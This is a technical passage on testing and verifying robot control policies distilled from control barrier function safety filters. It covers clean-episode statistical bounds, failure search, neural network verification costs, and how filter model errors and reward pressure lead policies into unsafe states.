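All these quantities measure the policy against the filter's constraints. A residual of zero means the policy satisfies the barrier condition computed with the filter's gain, obstacle sizes and motion model. If the filter underestimates an obstacle's radius, a perfectly distilled policy can hit that obstacle even though its label error is zero.

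## Testing and verifying the policy without its filter

The most direct way to detect a mistake in the filter is to run the policy without the filter and count collisions. The label error and the CBF residual can't reveal such a mistake.

### What a clean record proves

Gadipudi and colleagues ran their policies with local sensing on the training scenes for 1,800 episodes without the filter and recorded no collisions. If a policy collides in a fraction p of episodes, the chance of n episodes in a row without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit, the highest collision rate still plausible after n such episodes. This limit is about 3/n.

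| Clean episodes | 95% upper limit on the collision rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,800 | 0.17% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

If one test episode ends in a collision, a designer needs more episodes, about 4,740 in total, to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

The 1,800 episodes come from 18 policies, each tested for 100 episodes. There were three training runs for each combination of three scenes and two kinds of command. The 0.17% limit applies to the average of the 18 policies. A designer deploys one policy, and its 100 episodes support a looser limit of 2.95%. A third of the episodes had only one robot, so there were no others to avoid.

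An episode lasts at most 50 seconds, so the 1,800 episodes total at most 25 hours of simulated driving. That is too little to rule out a collision about every eight hours.

The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the policy because of its clean record. If a designer trains 20 policies that each collide in 3% of episodes, on average about one of them will get through 100 episodes without a collision, and the designer will keep that one. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their tests of a learned filter. They pick the safest of three saved versions of each controller on one set of episodes, then measure its safety on a separate set of 4,096. A clean result on the second set gives a limit of 0.07%.

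### Scenes that the test never draws

The upper limit holds only for scenes like those in the test. Suppose the policy always crashes in one particular arrangement, such as two robots meeting in a narrow gap, and the program that generates test scenes produces it once in 5,000 draws. There is a 70% chance that none of the 1,800 episodes includes it. If the robots are then deployed in a building with such a gap on the main route, they will crash every time they meet there.

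The coverage constant C also applies to test scenes. If C is 10, meaning that no kind of scene is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the 0.17% limit becomes 1.7%. No such limit covers a team larger than those tested, as the collisions with 16 robots showed.

A policy that gets through every test layout smoothly never has to recover from a bad position, so the tests don't show whether it can, and running more episodes of the same kind helps little.

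### Searching for failures

A program can search for the states with the largest CBF residuals instead of drawing states at random. The residual has a closed form, so the program can differentiate it through the policy network. It starts with a few thousand states and repeatedly moves each one a small step in the direction that increases its residual fastest, pulling back any state that leaves the region of interest. It then keeps the states where the residual exceeds the tolerance αρ, the gain times the margin.

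Such a search can find failures that random sampling would almost always miss. If a policy fails only when each of six inputs lies in a particular tenth of its range, only one random state in a million will show the failure. A gradient search can reach that region from outside it if the residual rises gradually towards it. If the residual is zero everywhere around the region, the gradient there is also zero and gives the search no direction.

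*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of search to improve a controller. The controller is trained together with a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from settling at its target and must decrease throughout the approach. The search looks in a chosen region for states where the function fails to decrease. The program adds these states to a buffer and trains on them until the search finds no new ones for a set number of rounds.

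Random sampling would have worked poorly for them because, for a cart balancing a pole, the region from which their trained controller was sure to recover filled less than 1% of the training domain. They also found that the search needs a controller that already mostly works, because otherwise failures accumulate faster than training removes them. A distilled policy should meet that condition.

The search may find states that the robot never reaches. A designer can instead search over starting conditions, changing the scene to reduce the smallest distance between the robots and anything they could hit. With four round obstacles, the positions and radii give 12 numbers to vary. Each candidate requires running a full episode, but any collision found this way happens in the simulator and doesn't depend on the filter's definition of safety. Failures may still exist even if neither search finds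 one.

### Logging what the filter would have done

A filter can also run alongside the policy without changing the actions the robot executes. At every step, the program records the filter's corrected action, the residual and the value of h.

Such a log shows how close the robot came to crashing as well as whether it crashed. Suppose a robot uses the gain of 3 and obstacle margin of 7.5 cm that Gadipudi and colleagues use for velocity commands. If it starts at the safety boundary and drives 0.5 m/s too fast for two steps, it uses up 4.6 cm of the margin before recovering. The collision count stays at zero, but the log shows that two more such steps would have caused a crash. A designer can therefore compare two policies by their largest violations before either collides.

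Gadipudi and colleagues plan to have each robot monitor its own share of the residuals during operation and to use the results to decide where to distil next. The monitoring takes little arithmetic, because computing the residuals doesn't require solving the filter's optimisation problem.

The log is most useful when the robot can't compute the full correction in time, because a robot that can might as well execute it. A program can compute the correction afterwards from a recorded run, using the positions and actions of all the robots. It has no time limit, so it doesn't matter that the joint filter for 20 robots takes a third of a control step. For the humanoid that climbs stairs without sensing them, cameras in a laboratory could supply the position of each riser.

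### Proving the condition cell by cell

A proof has to cover the individual states that tests and searches examine and all the states in between. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes checks on one decision of the policy from those on its behaviour over time. Tools for checking one decision are the most mature. To check behaviour over time, a program can repeatedly pass a set of states through the policy and the motion model, but the bounds on the set loosen at each step. If each step makes the bounds an extra 5% too wide, they are more than 11 times as wide as they should be after 50 steps.

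The barrier condition avoids this problem because a robot whose policy meets it throughout the safe set never leaves that set, apart from errors due to the time step. A proof that each single decision in the safe set meets the condition therefore covers all later times.

For example, suppose a very small network in the running example sets the robot's speed towards the obstacle to

v = max(0, 4h) − max(0, 2.2h)

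For positive h, the output v is 1.8h, which is always within the limit of 2h, but a program has to prove this for every h at once. The simplest method bounds each term separately. Between h = 0.4 and h = 0.5, the first term is at most 2 and the second, which is subtracted, is at least 0.88, so v is at most 1.12 m/s. This bound exceeds the strictest limit in that interval, 0.8 m/s, so the check is inconclusive.

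The program then splits the cell. For a cell that starts at h₀ and has width w, the bound is 1.8h₀ + 4w and the strictest limit is 2h₀, so the proof succeeds if w is at most 0.05h₀. At h₀ = 0.4, cells 2 cm wide are enough. The cells have to be narrower closer to the safety boundary, and no finite number of them can cover the region all the way to h = 0.

A 15 cm safety margin solves this, because the robot then doesn't collide as long as the residual stays below 0.3 m/s. The program only has to show that v is below 2h + 0.3, so cells at the boundary can be almost 7.5 cm wide. The program also has to check the states inside the margin, where h is negative. The network outputs zero there, which meets the relaxed condition all the way to the obstacle.

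Practical tools need fewer cells because they carry straight-line bounds through the network instead of plain intervals. On the cell from 0.4 to 0.5, the two terms are the lines 4h and 2.2h, so their difference is exactly 1.8h and one pass proves the condition. If the input of a max changes sign inside a cell, the tool bounds the max with one line above it and one below. This loses some precision, which splitting the cell recovers.

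*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) describes how to apply one such tool to controllers. The designer combines the policy, the motion model and the safety condition into one function that must be positive. The tool computes a linear lower bound on that function over a box of states. If the bound is positive throughout the box, the tool has proved the condition there. Otherwise, it splits the box and tries again. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The result is "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

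### How large a system the proofs can handle

The run times in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) give an idea of how long verification takes. They are for barrier functions that are themselves neural networks, verified by splitting the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. Each row of the table is one test system, and the last column gives the time that dReal, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear formulas, took to check the same network.

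| Layer widths of the network | Regions examined | Run time | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | no result |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | no result |

The run time depends on the number of regions and the time each one takes. The largest network took about 16 ms per region. The case that took 36 minutes used a small network that took only 0.7 ms per region, but it needed three million regions. Most of the splitting happened where the barrier value or the condition was close to zero.

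These proofs show that every state in the safe set has at least one available action that meets the barrier condition, so a filter built on that barrier always has a solution. They don't show that a trained policy will choose such an action. To check that, the designer has to replace the best available action in the condition with the policy's own, which makes the policy network part of the function that the tool must bound.

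Other researchers reduce the computation needed for verification. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) uses the fact that a network built from functions like max(0, x) is linear on each of many pieces of the state space. It checks each piece exactly, and listing the pieces takes most of the time. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) includes the bounds in the training loss, so the certificate is valid once training converges. It compares this method with FOSSIL, a tool that often alternates many times between training and verification.

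Most verification work on trained controllers concerns stability. Li and colleagues (2025) verified their controllers 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal on the systems that they could verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark with a neural controller for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them, so a proof applies to the approximation.

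Teams of robots are much harder to verify. With 20 slices along each state variable, a system with six variables has 64 million cells, which would take about 13 hours to check at the speed of Vertovec and colleagues' longest run. Five robots on a floor have ten position coordinates, and checking them the same way would take about 230 years. Splitting cells only where necessary and using newer hardware would greatly reduce these times, but Marzari and colleagues note that the number of checks can grow exponentially in the worst case.

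The rule that limits each robot to half of the allowed closing speed involves only that robot's own action and observations, so a designer could verify one robot's policy over all possible observations instead of over the joint state. This space is still large, because every neighbour within sensing range adds several inputs. For a policy that uses camera images, the proof would also need a model of which image the robot receives in each state.

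Marzari and colleagues also describe probabilistic methods, which bound the probability of an unsafe action within a region instead of proving that none can occur. These methods scale better than full proofs, but the policy may still fail in rare cases.

### Building the tolerance into the teacher

Hertneck and colleagues tighten their planning controller's constraints in advance so that it tolerates command errors up to a chosen size. They measure the share of runs in which the network that copies the controller keeps its errors within that size. To turn this measurement into a guarantee, they use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the measured share is likely to be from the true one.

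If a share q of N independent runs passes, the true share is at least q − ε with a confidence of

1 − exp(−2Nε²)

For an ε of one percentage point and 95% confidence, N has to be about 15,000. If every run passes, the formula for clean records shows that 299 runs are enough to establish, at the same confidence level, that the true share is at least 99%.

Unlike a collision count, this check can catch errors that don't cause a crash. If the policy makes a large error in open space, the run fails because the same error could be dangerous elsewhere. However, the check also fails a policy that chooses a different but equally safe action. Testing the residual instead of the imitation error avoids this problem.

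A margin ρ allows a residual of αρ, so doubling the margin doubles the permitted error, but the robot then needs any gap between two obstacles to be 2ρ wider than before. The guarantee also covers only the distribution of starting states that the designer sampled.

### When the filter itself is wrong

None of the checks that use h detect mistakes in h or in the motion model behind it. Zhang and colleagues measured the damage such mistakes can do. Their simplest system is a point moving along a line, with a commanded acceleration of up to one unit in either direction. The point has to stay between −1 and 1, but the reward is highest at −2 and 2. They trained policies behind several filters and left the filters on for testing. A less negative return is better, and the safety rates are for starting states from which the point can stay in range.

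| Filter | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None, best safe controller from analysis | −219.4 | 100% |
| Exact barrier | −219.4 | 100% |
| Barrier for a simplified model, gain 0.5 | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| Barrier for a simplified model, gain 3 | −187.5 | 0% |
| Learned filter | −220.6 | 100% |
| Learned filter, a quarter of the safety penalty | −208.2 | 0.01% |
| Learned filter, no data from a backup policy | −221.6 | 83.9% |

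The simplified model assumes the point can change its velocity instantly. With a gain of 3, the barrier allows a speed of 3d at a distance d from the limit. Stopping from that speed with one unit of braking takes a distance of 4.5d², which is more than d whenever d exceeds 0.22. At a distance of 0.5, for example, the filter allows a speed of 1.5, but the point would need a distance of 1.125 to stop. With a gain of 0.5, the allowed speeds are low enough that the point can stop in time from anywhere in the range, but it approaches the limit so slowly that it loses reward.

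The policy trained with a gain of 3 got a higher return than any safe controller can, so its return alone proves that it broke the constraint. This check is unavailable in most tasks because nobody knows the best safe return.

The same weakness appeared in a humanoid that had to avoid a protected region while walking. Zhang and colleagues applied a barrier filter to the walking policy's velocity command, treating the robot as a point that follows the command exactly. The filter kept the robot clear of the region in 99.95% of 4,096 runs with a gain of 0.1, but in only 94.8% with a gain of 5. A policy that perfectly copied the higher-gain filter would still fail in about one run in 19. Yang and colleagues used a barrier with the same kind of simplification in their humanoid obstacle test.

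Timing errors are similar. For Gadipudi and colleagues' acceleration-controlled robots, computing the action only once per step can use up nearly the whole margin. Delayed measurements also cause errors. If the robot in the running example receives its distance τ seconds late and drives exactly at the limit for that old distance, its speed is 2h(t − τ). By a standard result on delay equations, h stays positive only if ατ is at most 1/e, so with a gain of α = 2 the delay can be at most 0.18 s. With a longer delay, even a policy that follows the filter's rule perfectly crosses the boundary, though only slightly if the delay is just over the limit. Zhang and colleagues ran a controller 50 times a second on a physical humanoid with laser scans arriving ten times a second, but they did not measure the effects of delay.

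### Why a policy finds the filter's mistakes

A learned filter is too strict in some situations and too lax in others. The robot loses some reward in the first kind and can earn more in the second, so training pushes the policy toward the second kind.

Suppose the running example has ten equally good routes past the obstacle, each with a true speed limit of 1 m/s. A learned filter estimates each limit with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. A policy trained for reward takes the route with the highest permitted speed, which averages 1.15 m/s with ten routes and 1.25 m/s with 100. The filter's errors would look harmless on a random sample of states, but the policy favors the states where the filter most overestimates the limit.

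In Zhang and colleagues' table, the learned filter with a quarter of the usual penalty fits this pattern, since the policy earned more than the best safe controller and was almost never safe. Another of their tests suggests the same effect for single actions. They kept the learned estimate of which actions are safe but replaced the correction network with a search over 1,025 sampled actions. Among the actions the estimate accepted, the search picked the one closest to the proposal. Safety fell from 100% to 96.9% on a task in which a car circles within bounds. The search probably did worse because it picks actions close to the learned limit, where small errors in the estimate cause violations.

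Well-trained filters can withstand this pressure. When Zhang and colleagues froze their learned filter and trained a new policy behind it, the policy stayed safe in 99.98% of episodes of the line task and all episodes of the car task.

Comparing the policy with the filter can't reveal the filter's own errors. If the filter wrongly allows 1.15 m/s and the policy drives at that speed, the label error and the residual are zero and the silent log is empty. A proof that the policy meets the learned condition would also succeed. Distillation can even strengthen the error, because the reward-based regression gives extra weight to unsafe moves that earned a high reward in training.

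The remedy is a signal that doesn't come from the filter. One option is a reward that penalizes actual collisions, like that of Gadipudi and colleagues, because it also penalizes collisions the filter wrongly permits. Zhang and colleagues' policy gets no such penalty, since its reward leaves out safety by design. Another option is to verify the learned barrier itself, as Vertovec and colleagues do, before distilling from it. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* trains its filter in a learned motion model and makes it avoid both states that lead to failure and states where the model's predictions are uncertain. According to the paper's theory, the filter's safety carries over to the real system only as far as the model is accurate in the states treated as certain.

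### Cost and reach of each check

| Check | Cost | Assumes | Can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter-free episodes in simulation | about 3/p clean episodes to show a rate below p | the scenes and the simulator resemble actual use | common failures, including those due to the filter |
| Search over starting conditions | one episode per trial | the search can work its way towards a failure | rare collisions within the searched range |
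| Search for large residuals | gradient computations, no episodes | the barrier is right | states where the policy breaks the condition, reachable or not |
| Silent filter log | the filter's computation, if necessary after the run | the barrier is right | near misses in actual use |
| Cell-by-cell proof | seconds to hours for a few state variables, impractical for the joint state of a team | the barrier and the motion model are right | every violation in the region |
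| Tolerant teacher with sampled errors | extra margin and hundreds to thousands of runs | the teacher is right and the starting states are representative | errors too large for the margin, even without a crash |
| Runs on the physical machine | time, staff and possible damage | the test conditions resemble actual use | errors in the simulator, the motion model, the sensors and the timing |

Simulated episodes can easily be repeated thousands of times, but they can't expose a mistake present in both the simulator and the filter. Physical runs can expose such a mistake, but they are the hardest to repeat often enough. At ten minutes per flight, 2,995 clean quadrotor flights would take about 500 hours.
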